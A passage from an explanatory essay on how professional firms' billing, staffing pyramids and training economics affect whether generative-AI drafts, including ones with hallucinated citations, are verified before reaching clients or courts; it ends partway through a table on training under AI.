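# How Professional Firms' Fees, Staffing and Training Affect the Checking of AI Drafts

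## How professional firms charge, staff their work and train their juniors

Consulting, law and accounting firms now draft much of their work with generative AI, software that writes text by predicting likely words. Occasionally a firm sends a client a paid report, or files a document in court, that nobody has checked. Some of these drafts cite court cases, quotations or studies that do not exist, usually called hallucinations. Checking, or verification, means comparing a draft with its sources and testing its reasoning before it leaves the firm. Unverified deployment means delivering or otherwise using AI output before a competent person has checked it.

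Clients often cannot judge the quality of a legal brief or a market study well, even after receiving it. Economists call such work a credence good. Most of the checking therefore has to be done inside the firm, by people who know the subject. The firm's fees and staffing determine who does the checking and who pays for their time.

### The pyramid

In *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm*, Maister (2004) compared the consulting firm to a medieval craftsman's shop, with apprentices, journeymen and masters. The equity partners at the top own part of the firm and share its profit. They bring in clients and design the projects. Managers run the teams, and juniors do most of the analysis. Law firms have the same structure, with salaried lawyers called associates below the partners. Economists call this kind of arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, in which juniors handle the routine problems and pass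 the hard ones up. A firm's leverage is the number of non-partner staff per partner.

Maister gives the example of an invented firm, Guru Associates, whose typical project takes half of one senior's time and all the time of one manager and three juniors. The senior therefore supplies one of every nine hours worked on the project. That time also has to cover client meetings and the design of the work, so little of it is left for reading drafts closely.

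Partners accept this because staff hours are profitable. The firm pays a junior a salary and charges clients a multiple of it. Each Guru partner bills $300,000 a year and carries $40,000 of overhead, so a partner working alone would earn $260,000. With seven staff per partner, each partner earns $420,000, 38 percent of it from other people's work. Perlin (2025), in *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI*, gives a simpler example from law. An associate who costs $200,000 and brings in $400,000 of fees leaves $200,000, which covers the firm's other expenses before the rest goes to the partners.

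Maister thought leverage should be as high as the work allows, which is high for standardised jobs and very low for novel ones. He said firms could save senior time on standardised jobs through cheap junior hours and through tools such as templates and set procedures. Generative AI is one of these tools, and it competes directly with junior hours.

Juniors also benefit from the pyramid. They do routine work at modest pay in return for training and a chance of promotion, an exchange that might be called the apprenticeship bargain. Guru promotes 80 percent of its juniors to manager after four years, and half of its managers to partner four years after that. Some prestigious firms promote a much smaller share and still fill their places because, in Maister's account, recruits treat a few years there as a further degree.

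### The arithmetic of profit per partner

Maister (1994), in *Results and Rewards in the Multi-Group Firm*, broke profit per partner into four factors, and Grasl (2009), in *Key performance indicators in professional service firms*, wrote them out as ratios:

profit ÷ partners = (profit ÷ fees) × (fees ÷ hours) × (hours ÷ professionals) × (professionals ÷ partners)

In words, profit per partner is margin × rate × hours per professional × professionals per partner. Everything on the right cancels except profit and partners, so the equation is true of any firm by arithmetic. It shows where a change in working habits will appear in partners' income, but not what causes what.

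KM/JD Consulting's *Law Firm Profitability Cases* (2011) describes a hypothetical law firm with 100 partners who each bill 1,500 hours a year at $600 an hour, and 250 associates who each bill 2,000 hours at $300. Partners bring in $90 million and associates $150 million. The firm's expenses are $144 million.

| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | ($240m − $144m) ÷ $240m | 40% |
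| Rate | $240m ÷ 650,000 hours | $369 |
| Hours per professional | 650,000 ÷ 350 | 1,857 |
| Professionals per partner | 350 ÷ 100 | 3.5 |

Multiplied together, these give $960,000 per partner. (The last factor counts the partners themselves, so 3.5 professionals per partner is a leverage of 2.5.)

In one variant of the example, each partner at the same firm moves an hour a week from unpaid to paid work. Costs don't change, so the full $600 an hour is profit, and each partner earns $30,000 more a year. By the same arithmetic, a partner who spends an hour a week on checking that no client pays for gives up $30,000 a year, as long as other paying work could have filled the hour.

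### Ways of charging

Under hourly billing, the client pays a set rate for each hour of work. As Perlin describes it, the client agrees to rates for named lawyers and staff, who record what they did and for how long, often in tenths of an hour. The firm then sends an invoice, and the client negotiates reductions and pays. The partners keep whatever remains after expenses as profit.

Those reductions lower the collection rate, which is the share of the standard price of recorded hours that the client pays. *The law firm economic model (hourly billing)* makes this rate a separate factor in the profit formula. In another of the model's variants, KM/JD Consulting assumes that the firm writes off 5 percent of partner hours and 10 percent of associate hours, for a collection rate of about 92 percent. Halving the write-offs and selling the saved hours to other clients raises profit per partner by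 11 percent. An example in the Law Society of Ireland's *The profit motive* shows that a low collection rate can cancel the pyramid's advantage. A partner with a leverage of 1.0 who collects 95 percent contributes €979,000 to the firm, while one with a leverage of 4.2 who collects 75 percent contributes €976,000. Junior hours add to profit only if clients pay for them, and the same is true of an hour that a second lawyer spends rereading the first one's draft.

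A fixed fee is agreed in advance and does not change with the hours worked, so the firm benefits from any time it saves. In a hypothetical example from KM/JD Consulting, lawyers finish their fixed-fee work in 10 percent less time and use the time saved to do more of it, which raises profit on that work by 28 percent. A success-based fee depends on the result. A claimant's lawyer may take a percentage of the damages, or a consultant a share of the savings. Under either arrangement, an extra hour of checking raises the firm's costs but not its fee, though with a success-based fee, a mistake that loses the case also loses the fee.

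Large American law firms mostly charge by the hour. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*, hourly billing makes up 80 percent or more of fee arrangements. Consultants more often mix fixed prices with day rates. At the software consultancy that Grasl studied, fixed-price projects were harder to sell and riskier but earned more, while projects charged by time mostly involved a single consultant and so gave the firm little leverage. Auditors usually agree a fee with the client for the year's audit, based on the hours they expect to need. American rules forbid them to take a success-based fee from an audit client, because it would give them a financial reason to find the accounts in order.

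Associates may have an incentive to record hours even on work that the firm has not sold by the hour. They earn salaries, sometimes with a bonus for reaching an hours target, and Perlin notes that firms often still count hours to measure productivity when the client has agreed a fixed fee. Some clients also ask for the hours, and then pay either the quote or the hourly total, whichever is lower.

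### The path of a draft

Before AI, a partner working on a court brief settled the line of argument and handed the research to an associate, who searched a legal database, read the cases and wrote a draft. A more senior lawyer marked it up and the associate revised it, perhaps several times. The partner then read it for strategy, someone checked the citations, and a lawyer signed it. In consulting, the junior gathered data and built the spreadsheets and slides, the manager traced doubtful figures to their source, and the partner tested the recommendation. Audit teams worked in much the same way, but documented their work so that an outsider could inspect it later. Staff recorded each test, and managers and partners signed to show that they had reviewed it.

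Each stage caught a different kind of mistake. Managers and partners looked for weak reasoning, or for a case that did not quite support the sentence it was cited for. They seldom had to check whether the case existed, because the junior had found and read it to write the draft. The junior also had some idea of what the draft left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors in a text, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A reviewer can look up a citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

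Juniors learned by doing the same work. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that writing forty draft motions to dismiss a case gives an associate an intuition that reading forty good examples would not. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. The training cost the firm little because clients were paying for the drafts. But its quality varied. Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* points out that feedback depended on which seniors had time, and that nobody had designed the system to produce good judgment reliably. Comparisons between AI and the old apprenticeship should therefore be based on the training juniors actually received.

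AI removes most of the first-draft stage. The Harvard center interviewed chief operating officers and partners at ten of the 100 largest American firms, and reports that one system for answering complaints in high-volume litigation cut associate time from 16 hours to three or four minutes. At KM/JD Consulting's $300 an hour, that reduces $4,800 of billable work to a single $30 entry. Those few minutes leave the associate no time to read the authorities in the draft. Checking that they exist, which used to happen in the course of drafting, becomes a separate job that somebody has to assign and do.

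Other steps get faster but still have to be done. AI can search and summarise, and Williams says lawyers already have adequate software for looking up citations. People are left mostly with judgment. Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, gives the examples of deciding whether the draft serves the client's aims and which precedents matter to this argument before this judge. The firms in the Harvard interviews expected lawyers to shift their hours towards such work. One interviewee hoped to reverse a split in which 80 percent of the time went to collecting information and 20 percent to analysis. These are hopes, not measurements, and they come from people in charge of installing the systems.

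Juniors used to learn research first, then drafting, and judgment last. LLRX's *Before Judgment* observes that a first-year lawyer with AI can now produce polished work before having the instincts to evaluate it. The first person able to check such a draft properly may then be the manager or the partner, who has the fewest hours to give it. A review stage also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* recounts how, in April 2026, the firm's own citation review missed material invented by AI that opposing counsel then found.

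### Duties to check

American lawyers have to check AI drafts, whatever their firm's business model. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) explain how these rules apply to AI drafts. The duties of competence and diligence require lawyers to understand that AI tools can fabricate and to verify what the tools produce. The duty of supervision makes partners and managers responsible for making sure that juniors and assistants do the same. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who files a document also certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it. Unknowingly filing a false citation is a failure of competence or diligence. It becomes a breach of candour towards the court if the lawyer stands by the citation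 after learning, or having strong reason to know, that it is false. Restrepo and colleagues add that a failure to verify does not automatically lead to sanctions, which depend on the facts.

The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the model rules to generative AI. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that lawyers have almost nothing to base that judgment on, because existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one moment, not how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would spot them. The objection seems right, and it leaves the standard loosest on when a lawyer may check less, which is where a busy lawyer would want it loose. New York's courts are more definite about invented authorities. Since June 2026,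 their judges have been able to adopt a model rule under which whoever signs a filing certifies that they have reviewed it carefully and made sure that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes.

The opinion lets a lawyer who bills by the hour charge only for time actually spent. For example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing the tool may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft for accuracy and completeness, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers generally may not charge a client for learning to use a tool that they will use for all their clients. The opinion also warns that charging the same fixed fee as before may be unreasonable if AI has made the job much quicker, so a law firm cannot count on keeping the whole saving.

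Consultants have no equivalent licence and owe no such duty to a court. Their contracts, the law of negligence and their reputation hold them to a standard. In 2025, for example, Deloitte's Australian firm repaid part of its fee for a government report with invented references. Auditors need a licence and answer to a regulator. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audits of listed companies, reads the working papers and can fine a firm whose partners signed off on work they had not properly reviewed.

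## Economic theory of fees, staffing and the decision to check

Even where a duty to check exists, somebody has to decide how many hours a particular draft gets. A firm that cares only about profit will check a draft if

fall in the probability of an error × chance that someone catches the error × loss if they do > cost of checking

The loss includes refunds, fines, damages and the work the firm fails to win afterwards. The chance that someone catches the error depends heavily on the kind of work. Opposing lawyers check a court brief for mistakes, while a client may file a market study away after one meeting.

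### When checking pays

For illustration, suppose checking a draft takes 4 hours, costs the firm $300 an hour in salary and overhead, and cuts the probability of a serious error from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Under a fixed fee, the client pays the same whether or not the firm checks a draft, so the firm bears the whole $1,200 cost of checking. Checking removes nine errors from every hundred drafts, so it pays only if the average error would cost the firm more than $1,200 ÷ 0.09, or about $13,300. That average includes errors that nobody ever finds, which cost the firm nothing. If one error in four would be found, the average loss from those found has to exceed about $53,300.

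Under hourly billing at $600, the firm bills $2,400 for the same four hours. If the client pays at least half of that, the check covers its $1,200 cost, even if nobody would ever have found the error. If the client pays only 40 percent, the firm recovers $960 and is $240 short, so the check breaks even only if the expected loss per error is at least about $2,700. If the client refuses to pay for checking at all, that threshold returns to $13,300.

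A lawyer on a success-based fee also absorbs the $1,200, but risks losing the fee as well. If the fee for winning is $100,000 and an error that the other side discovers cuts the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, each discovered error costs $30,000 in expected fees. If the other side discovers half of all errors, the expected loss per error is $15,000, and checking is barely worthwhile. With a $50,000 fee, the expected loss would be $7,500, and checking would be justified only if the error also risked some other loss, such as a fine. A consultant who takes a share of the client's savings may gain from an error if it exaggerates the savings and the client never notices.

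These sums depend on how busy the firm is. If another client would pay $600 an hour in full for the same four hours, checking costs the firm $2,400 in lost fees, and the fixed-fee threshold doubles to about $26,700. An hourly firm that collects only 75 percent of its bill for checking gives up $600, so it needs an expected loss of about $6,700 to justify checking. In a slack month, an hour of checking by salaried juniors costs almost nothing under any fee, because the firm pays them anyway. Workload could therefore affect the decision to check as much as the type of fee does.

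### What the client can see

Clients would often want more checking than the firm finds worthwhile. If an error in a report costs the client $100,000, a $1,200 check that cuts the risk of error by nine percentage points is worth $9,000 to the client. A client who could observe the checking would be willing to pay for it.

When a report is a credence good, the client can't tell on delivery whether the firm checked it, and in this example an unchecked report is right nine times in ten. A promise to check is therefore worth little to the client, and a firm that keeps the promise is $1,200 worse off than a competitor that breaks it.

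Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem wherever people sell AI work. They describe a "lemons market", in which buyers cannot tell careful sellers from reckless ones, so cheap unchecked work crowds out the rest. They expect buyers to pay more for credible proof of how the work was produced, including who approved it. They also expect some sellers to compete by insuring the result, because a firm that promises to cover the client's losses has a reason to check its work even if the client can't see it doing so.

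Hourly billing makes checking a little more visible because the hours appear on the invoice. But the client still can't tell whether the firm needed those hours or used them well, and a seller of credence goods can sell too much as well as too little. Clients who suspect padding may refuse to pay for a second reader. The collection rate on checking therefore depends partly on trust and may be lower than the firm's average. Large companies with their own lawyers are better placed because they can read the work closely and switch firms.

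### Hourly billing and the use of AI

How a firm charges also affects whether it uses AI at all. Suppose a draft takes ten hours to write by hand or half an hour with AI, and checking it takes four hours either way. The firm's costs are $300 an hour. Hourly clients are billed $600 an hour and pay their bills in full, and the fixed fee is $6,000. The table gives the firm's profit before any loss from errors.

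| Way of working | Hours | Cost | Profit, hourly | Profit, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| AI draft, checked | 4.5 | $1,350 | $1,350 | $4,650 |
| AI draft, unchecked | 0.5 | $150 | $150 | $5,850 |

The hourly firm earns most by writing the draft by hand. If it uses AI, it earns $1,200 more by checking the result. The fixed-fee firm gains $1,650 by switching to AI with a check, and another $1,200 by skipping the check. Because hourly billing pays for time, it can both discourage AI use and favour checking when AI is used.

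Producing fewer AI drafts and checking a larger share of them would each reduce the number that go unchecked, but a comparison between firms has to distinguish the two. A firm that produces ten AI drafts and checks half of them sends out five unchecked drafts, and so does a firm that produces fifty and checks 90% of them.

The hourly column assumes that staff sit idle in the hours they save. A firm with a queue of paying clients can sell those hours to someone else, and then loses nothing by using AI. A client who knows that another firm charges for 4.5 hours will also eventually refuse to pay for ten. Formal Opinion 512 bars American lawyers from keeping the old profit by billing for the hours saved.

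### Knowledge hierarchies

*Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2005) offers an explanation of why lawyers work in hierarchies. Learning a difficult area of law takes the same effort no matter how often the lawyer uses it, so an expert should spend as much time as possible on hard problems and leave the easy ones to others.

In their model, problems run from easy to hard. Juniors learn to solve a share q of them and pass the rest to a manager who has learned more. Each person has time to handle one client's worth of problems, and a team of n juniors and one manager takes on n + 1 clients. The juniors pass up a share 1 − q of the total, and this has to fit into the manager's time:

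(1 − q) × (n + 1) = 1

The manager can support one junior if juniors can solve half of the problems, three if they can solve three-quarters, and nine if they can solve nine-tenths. Leverage therefore depends on how much the juniors know. Teaching them more is worthwhile because it saves the manager's time.

The model also predicts that pyramids will be more common and steeper in bigger markets. In a small town, a lawyer who handles only tax cases may run out of clients. Demand is steadier in a city, so more lawyers specialise and learn their field in depth. They then gain more from having juniors deal with the easy work.

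Garicano and Hubbard tested this on confidential data about thousands of law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. They compared counties with more and less employment, adjusting for local industries and population. Where employment was twice as high, the share of lawyers who worked in an office with at least one associate was 4.3 percentage points higher, and the share who were generalists in offices without associates was about 5 points lower. The main pattern also appeared among small, isolated counties, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because city lawyers get harder cases from elsewhere. As the model predicts, the pattern was far weaker for the division of work between lawyers and other staff, where the law limits what a lawyer may delegate. Garicano and Hubbard (2007) later estimated, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, that dividing work by difficulty raises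 American lawyers' output by at least 30 percent.

This evidence has little direct bearing on checking. The model leaves out incentives, and Garicano and Hubbard argue against the view that hierarchies exist mainly so that bosses can monitor teams. An earlier version of the census study, their *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* (2004), found that 73 percent of law offices had no associates and 11 percent had exactly one, and an office with one associate has no team to monitor. Their argument about why hierarchies exist is reasonable, but they accept that partners monitor associates' work. If an associate works for a single partner, that partner may be the only other person who reads the draft.

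The more important assumption for AI is that juniors recognise the problems they can't solve. A junior who is stuck asks the manager, but when an AI system invents a case, the answer looks finished and nobody takes the problem to the manager. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this to the model as a hallucination rate, and also include the time people need to validate and correct AI output. They assume people can validate output only within their own area of knowledge. A junior who can solve three-quarters of the problems can check the AI's answers to those. For the remaining quarter, the junior has to recognise that the problem is too hard for them, which is more difficult when the AI has already given an answer.

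### Review time and leverage

A partner with six hours a week for review can spend two hours on each of three drafts. If AI lets the team produce nine drafts, the partner has 40 minutes for each.

The effect on errors depends on how quickly the partner finds them. Suppose that 10 percent of drafts contain a serious error, that two hours of review catches 90 percent of those errors, and that each extra minute catches the same share of the remaining errors. Then 40 minutes of review catches about 54 percent, and the share of released drafts with a serious error rises from 1 percent to 4.6 percent. Because the partner also releases three times as many drafts, the number released with a serious error rises about fourteenfold. Under these assumptions, giving three drafts the full two hours and releasing six unread would let even more errors through.

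AI can also remove a layer of review. If the firm no longer employs juniors, the partner may be a draft's only reader. In the table below, a junior reader catches 60 percent of errors, independently of the partner. The error rate in first drafts stays at 10 percent whether a person or AI writes them.

| Arrangement | Drafts a week | Partner time per draft | Released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
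| Juniors draft and check, no AI | 3 | 2 hours | 0.4% |
| AI replaces the juniors | 3 | 2 hours | 1.0% |
| AI replaces the juniors, and the partner spends 3 hours saved on supervision on review | 3 | 3 hours | 0.3% |
| AI drafts, juniors stay as checkers | 9 | 40 minutes | 1.9% |
| AI replaces the juniors | 9 | 40 minutes | 4.6% |

Cutting the juniors lowers leverage. At three drafts a week, this raises the error rate from 0.4 to 1.0 percent if the partner's review time stays the same, but lowers it to 0.3 percent if the partner has more time to read. At nine drafts a week, keeping the juniors as checkers cuts the error rate by more than half. So higher leverage can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how many drafts each partner has to release and whether the juniors read them.

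Leverage is the number of people per partner, so it is a poor measure of how thinly a firm spreads its reviewers when AI changes the number of drafts per person. A firm could halve its leverage and still have each partner signing twice as much work.

Economists who have added AI to models of hierarchy don't agree on what will happen to leverage either. In Xu and colleagues' model, the number of juniors per expert first shrinks, because AI takes over junior tasks and the firm needs fewer juniors but about as many experts. As AI improves further, the ratio grows, because the firm hires more knowledgeable juniors who refer fewer problems upwards, so each expert can support more of them. Xu and colleagues warn that a firm that flattens its hierarchy too early may create a bottleneck in quality control just when it needs expert oversight most. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence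 in the Knowledge Economy*, find that a basic AI that can work on its own moves people from routine work to solving harder problems. With a more advanced one, the least knowledgeable people take their questions to the AI instead of to a person.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, focuses on the manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of supervising each person, but some decisions still need the manager, so each subordinate requires a minimum share of the manager's time. If that share is 5 percent, no manager can supervise more than 20 people, however good the AI. When managers can supervise more people, a firm also needs fewer layers of management. By Farach's formula, 64 workers need three layers if each manager supervises four people, but only two if each supervises eight.

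Farach assumes this minimum and does not measure it. It is also a minimum per person, whereas a partner's review time depends on the number of drafts. If AI triples what each junior produces, each junior could need more of the partner's time, and the partner might supervise fewer people.

### Two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues approach the problem from the cost of each task. They define two costs:

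cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is sound. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Experience shortens the delay, because an expert can often predict how the work will turn out.

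A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It checks the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay. Unverified deployment is therefore privately rational when both of these conditions hold:

cost to automate < wage

cost to verify ≥ verification budget

Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect it to grow, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and expert time does not. They also expect experts to become scarcer as AI takes over the work that used to train them, a process they call the "missing junior loop".

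The firm sets its checking budget by comparing the cost of checking with the liability that checking avoids. At the best budget, the last dollar spent on checking saves one dollar of expected liability. This is the checking inequality applied to all of the firm's AI work instead of to one draft. If the firm never pays for the harm its errors cause, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. The budget rises when the firm does more AI work, because more liability is at stake, and falls when the AI is more reliable.

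In this model, experience speeds up checking but also raises wages, so it does not always make checking cheaper. If a partner checks twice as fast as a manager but costs three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 percent more. That would make firms more likely to send out difficult work unchecked, even if they employ the right experts.

The theory fits a ten-year market forecast quite well, because nobody can check the forecast properly for years, and by then few people will trace a failed strategy back to a page in a consultant's report. It fits an invented citation badly, because looking up a case is quick and citations therefore count as easy to verify under these definitions. If a lawyer files one unchecked, the effort of checking is unlikely to be the main reason. It seems more likely that the lawyer underestimated the chance of an error, or that the person who skipped the check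 did not expect to bear the loss.

### The employee's decision

Often the person deciding whether to check is a junior with a deadline, whose interests differ from the firm's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this decision. (*The verification divide*, a training module on using AI at work, notes that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026.) An employee can do a task by hand or hand it to an AI system, and in the second case decides how much effort to put into checking. If the employee finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The probability that a task given to the AI ends well is

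AI's success rate + AI's error rate × share of errors caught × employee's success rate

The employee weighs success and failure against their own effort. Their payoff is linear in the share of work they hand over to the AI, so it is best to hand over either everything or nothing. They can therefore do the task themselves, hand it over unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. A small difference in ability can move someone from one of these options to another.

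Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an employee who gets 75 percent of tasks right and an AI that gets 65 percent right. The employee gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The firm gains 14 and loses 12, and bears only 30 percent of the cost of the employee's effort. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand, the employee's payoff is 2.0 from working by hand and 3.1 from handing the task to the AI and not checking the result. Handing it over unchecked lowers the firm's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9. Skipping the check can therefore be the employee's best choice given what they stand to gain, rather than a sign of laziness or gullibility.

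Whether this employee checks depends on how good they are at finding errors. With the same numbers, an employee who would catch fewer than about 26 percent of the AI's errors at full effort does not check at all. One who would catch between 26 and 43 percent checks, but finds so few errors that the firm would do better if the employee wrote the draft by hand. The firm gains from the AI only if the employee would catch more than about 43 percent.

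Better AI can leave the firm worse off. A faster employee might need only 1 unit of effort for the same task. With the 65 percent AI, this employee prefers to work by hand, for a payoff of 3.5, over handing the task to the AI unchecked, for 3.1. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the payoff from handing the task over rises to 3.8. An employee who is poor at checking will then switch, and the firm's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect.

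A tight time limit also leads to more unchecked work. Some employees who would have done the work by hand can't finish in time, and those who are also poor at checking hand over the AI draft unchecked. This suggests that the partner with 40 minutes per draft may stop checking altogether past some point, rather than simply read faster.

Huang and colleagues also compare remedies. Giving employees a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed results. If the firm can observe checking and pays employees directly for it, more of them check and the range in which AI leaves the firm worse off shrinks. In the example above, a reward of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort lowers the cut-off for checking from 26 to about 22 percent of errors.

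Counting an associate's hours towards a bonus target is a reward of this kind, so hourly billing can encourage more checking through the associate's pay as well as the firm's revenue. But a time sheet only records how long the associate spent on a draft, which doesn't show how carefully they read it.

None of this is evidence about real firms. Huang and colleagues chose the parameters to make the different outcomes visible. They also fit the model to data on clinicians who made diagnoses with and without AI, but they present this as a demonstration of how to estimate the parameters, not as a test of the model.

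### The verification-value paradox

If checking takes nearly as long as writing, AI saves little however the firm charges. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this is often true in law, because lawyers must not mislead the court and AI systems are opaque and have no connection to reality. The more time AI saves in drafting, the more lawyers must check by hand, so the net value to them is often negligible.

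*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, rejects Yuvaraj's argument. It argues that AI adds no new duty, because lawyers already verify junior memos, expert reports and drafts by partners, and that editing a reasonable first draft is faster than writing from scratch. The reply points out that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than other cases, and that much of his argument concerns court work and general-purpose chatbots. It adds that many litigators rely on cases they have never read, so the old standard of checking was lower than the paradox implies.

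A reader's comment under the same article defends Yuvaraj. The reader argues that a lawyer may have to search for a long time to show that an invented case does not exist, a problem that ordinary textbooks and citation indexes don't create. The reader adds that the checker also has to look for what the AI left out.

Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the two sides are considering different errors. In the ten-hour example, AI saves nothing only if the check takes 9.5 hours. Looking up the citations in a brief shouldn't take that long, even if a few can't be found. But finding a precedent the draft omits can mean redoing the research, which removes most of the saving. Slaw is probably right about a routine contract or letter, and Yuvaraj about a brief that depends on complete research.

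Using AI can save time and still cost a firm more, because the check may have to go to someone more senior than the person who would have written the draft. A junior's ten hours of drafting cost $3,000. With AI, the junior spends half an hour on the draft. If the checker's time costs more than about $710 an hour, four hours of checking uses up the whole saving, even though the total time has fallen by more than half.

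Yuvaraj's argument is about the value of AI to lawyers who fully meet their duties. A firm can still profit from AI by checking less than those duties require. If the paradox holds for some kind of work, large savings on that work would be a reason to suspect that the firm is skipping some checks.

### Checking with AI

Firms could also use software to check drafts, which clearly helps with some errors. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database compares the draft with an outside record, so any weaknesses it shares with the drafter don't matter. Catalini and colleagues treat such checks as ordinary work that machines can take over. People are left to check what nobody has found a way to measure, such as whether a case really supports the argument.

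Having a second AI model check the draft is riskier, because it may have been trained on similar data and make similar mistakes. Suppose the drafting model makes a serious error in 10 percent of drafts, and the checking model catches 80 percent of the errors that fall outside any blind spot the two models share. If they share no blind spot, 2 percent of drafts still contain a serious error after checking. If half of the errors fall in a shared blind spot, 6 percent do. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for shared errors in their model, but they assume its size. The actual overlap between two models' blind spots has to be measured, and it probably differs between a second copy of the same model and a different system with access to the original sources.

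An AI checker can also miss errors because the task is hard. *The verification divide* cites a July 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. On text tasks, the best model found the step where the agent went wrong 73.9 percent of the time. Its success rate was 94 percent on short runs and 50 percent on long ones. Checking a legal brief is a different task, but the result suggests that AI checkers are weaker on long pieces of work, which also take humans the most time to check.

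A firm that overrates its AI checker may cut back on human checking. Suppose a four-hour human check still costs $1,200 and removes 90 percent of the remaining errors. If the firm believes that 2 percent of drafts contain an error after the AI check, it will expect the human check to pay for itself only when the expected loss per error is above about $66,700. If the true figure is 6 percent, the threshold is only about $22,200. A firm with an expected loss of $40,000 per error would therefore drop the human check and lose money.

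## Economic theory of training when AI does junior work

Professional firms have mostly trained their own checkers. Economists have long asked why a firm would train anyone in skills that a competitor can use.

### Becker's problem

In his theory of human capital, Gary Becker distinguished skills that are useful at only one firm from general skills that are useful anywhere. Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 of its partners' time teaching an associate general skills that make the associate's work worth $50,000 a year more. A rival that spent nothing on the training can offer the associate a raise of nearly $50,000. The first firm has to match the offer or lose the associate, and it can't recover its $100,000 either way.

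*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) recounts Becker's conclusion that workers would pay for general training themselves, for instance by accepting lower wages. But new graduates often can't afford to pay enough, and they can't easily borrow the money because a lender can't repossess what they have learned.

Firms could recover the cost of training juniors by billing clients for their work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that charges $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees cover the associate's salary and training during the learning period, so the firm has its money back before a rival makes an offer.

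Perlin's associate, who costs $200,000 a year and brings in $400,000, shows how much training depends on those fees. If a partner gives up two paid hours a week at $600 an hour to teach the associate, the teaching costs about $60,000 a year, and the firm still makes about $140,000. If AI takes over half of the associate's billable work and no other billable work replaces it, the associate brings in only enough to cover their own cost, and the firm loses about $60,000 a year by teaching them.

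A firm in that position would rather hire people someone else has trained. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, point out that companies' in-house legal departments have done this for years. This approach works only while enough law firms keep training lawyers.

### Paying for training with work

The firm gets its money back through billing only if the associate stays long enough. Garicano and Rayo (2017) argue in *Relational knowledge transfers* that the firm can keep a junior by holding some knowledge back. In their model, the junior starts with no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, but stays because there is more to learn. The firm keeps everything the junior produces until training ends.

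A simplified version shows how this determines the length of training. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained graduate, T the length of training in years, and r the discount rate, or how much less a payment is worth for each year of delay.

1. A junior with s years of training left can quit and earn their current output every year from now on, or stay and earn Y every year once training ends. They stay only if their current output is no more than Y × e^(−rs).
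2. The firm gains from a more productive junior, so it teaches right up to that limit. The junior's output starts at Y × e^(−rT) and grows at rate r.
3. Discounted back to the first day, each year of training is worth the same amount to the firm, so the total is T × Y × e^(−rT).
4. Longer training gives the firm more years of output, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The total is highest when T = 1/r.

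At that length, the junior starts with an output of Y ÷ e, where e is Euler's number (about 2.718), or about 37 percent of a graduate's output. The firm teaches this much on the first day for free, and the junior works in return for the rest. At a discount rate of 10 percent, training lasts ten years. In the model, the firm could teach everything at once, and goes slowly only to get more work from the junior in return.

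Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an automation threshold. AI can do the work of a junior whose knowledge is below it, so that junior has nothing to pay with. AI may also make a fully trained expert more productive. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

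If the ratio is above e, training lasts as long as it did before AI and is at least as profitable for the firm. This is probably because, as in the simplified version, the firm would have started the junior at Y ÷ e anyway, which is above the AI threshold. If the ratio is below e, the firm has to give away more knowledge on the first day to make the junior useful, and has less left to sell. The table gives invented examples at a discount rate of 10 percent.

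| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e | Ratio near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate's yearly output | $400,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | none | $150,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
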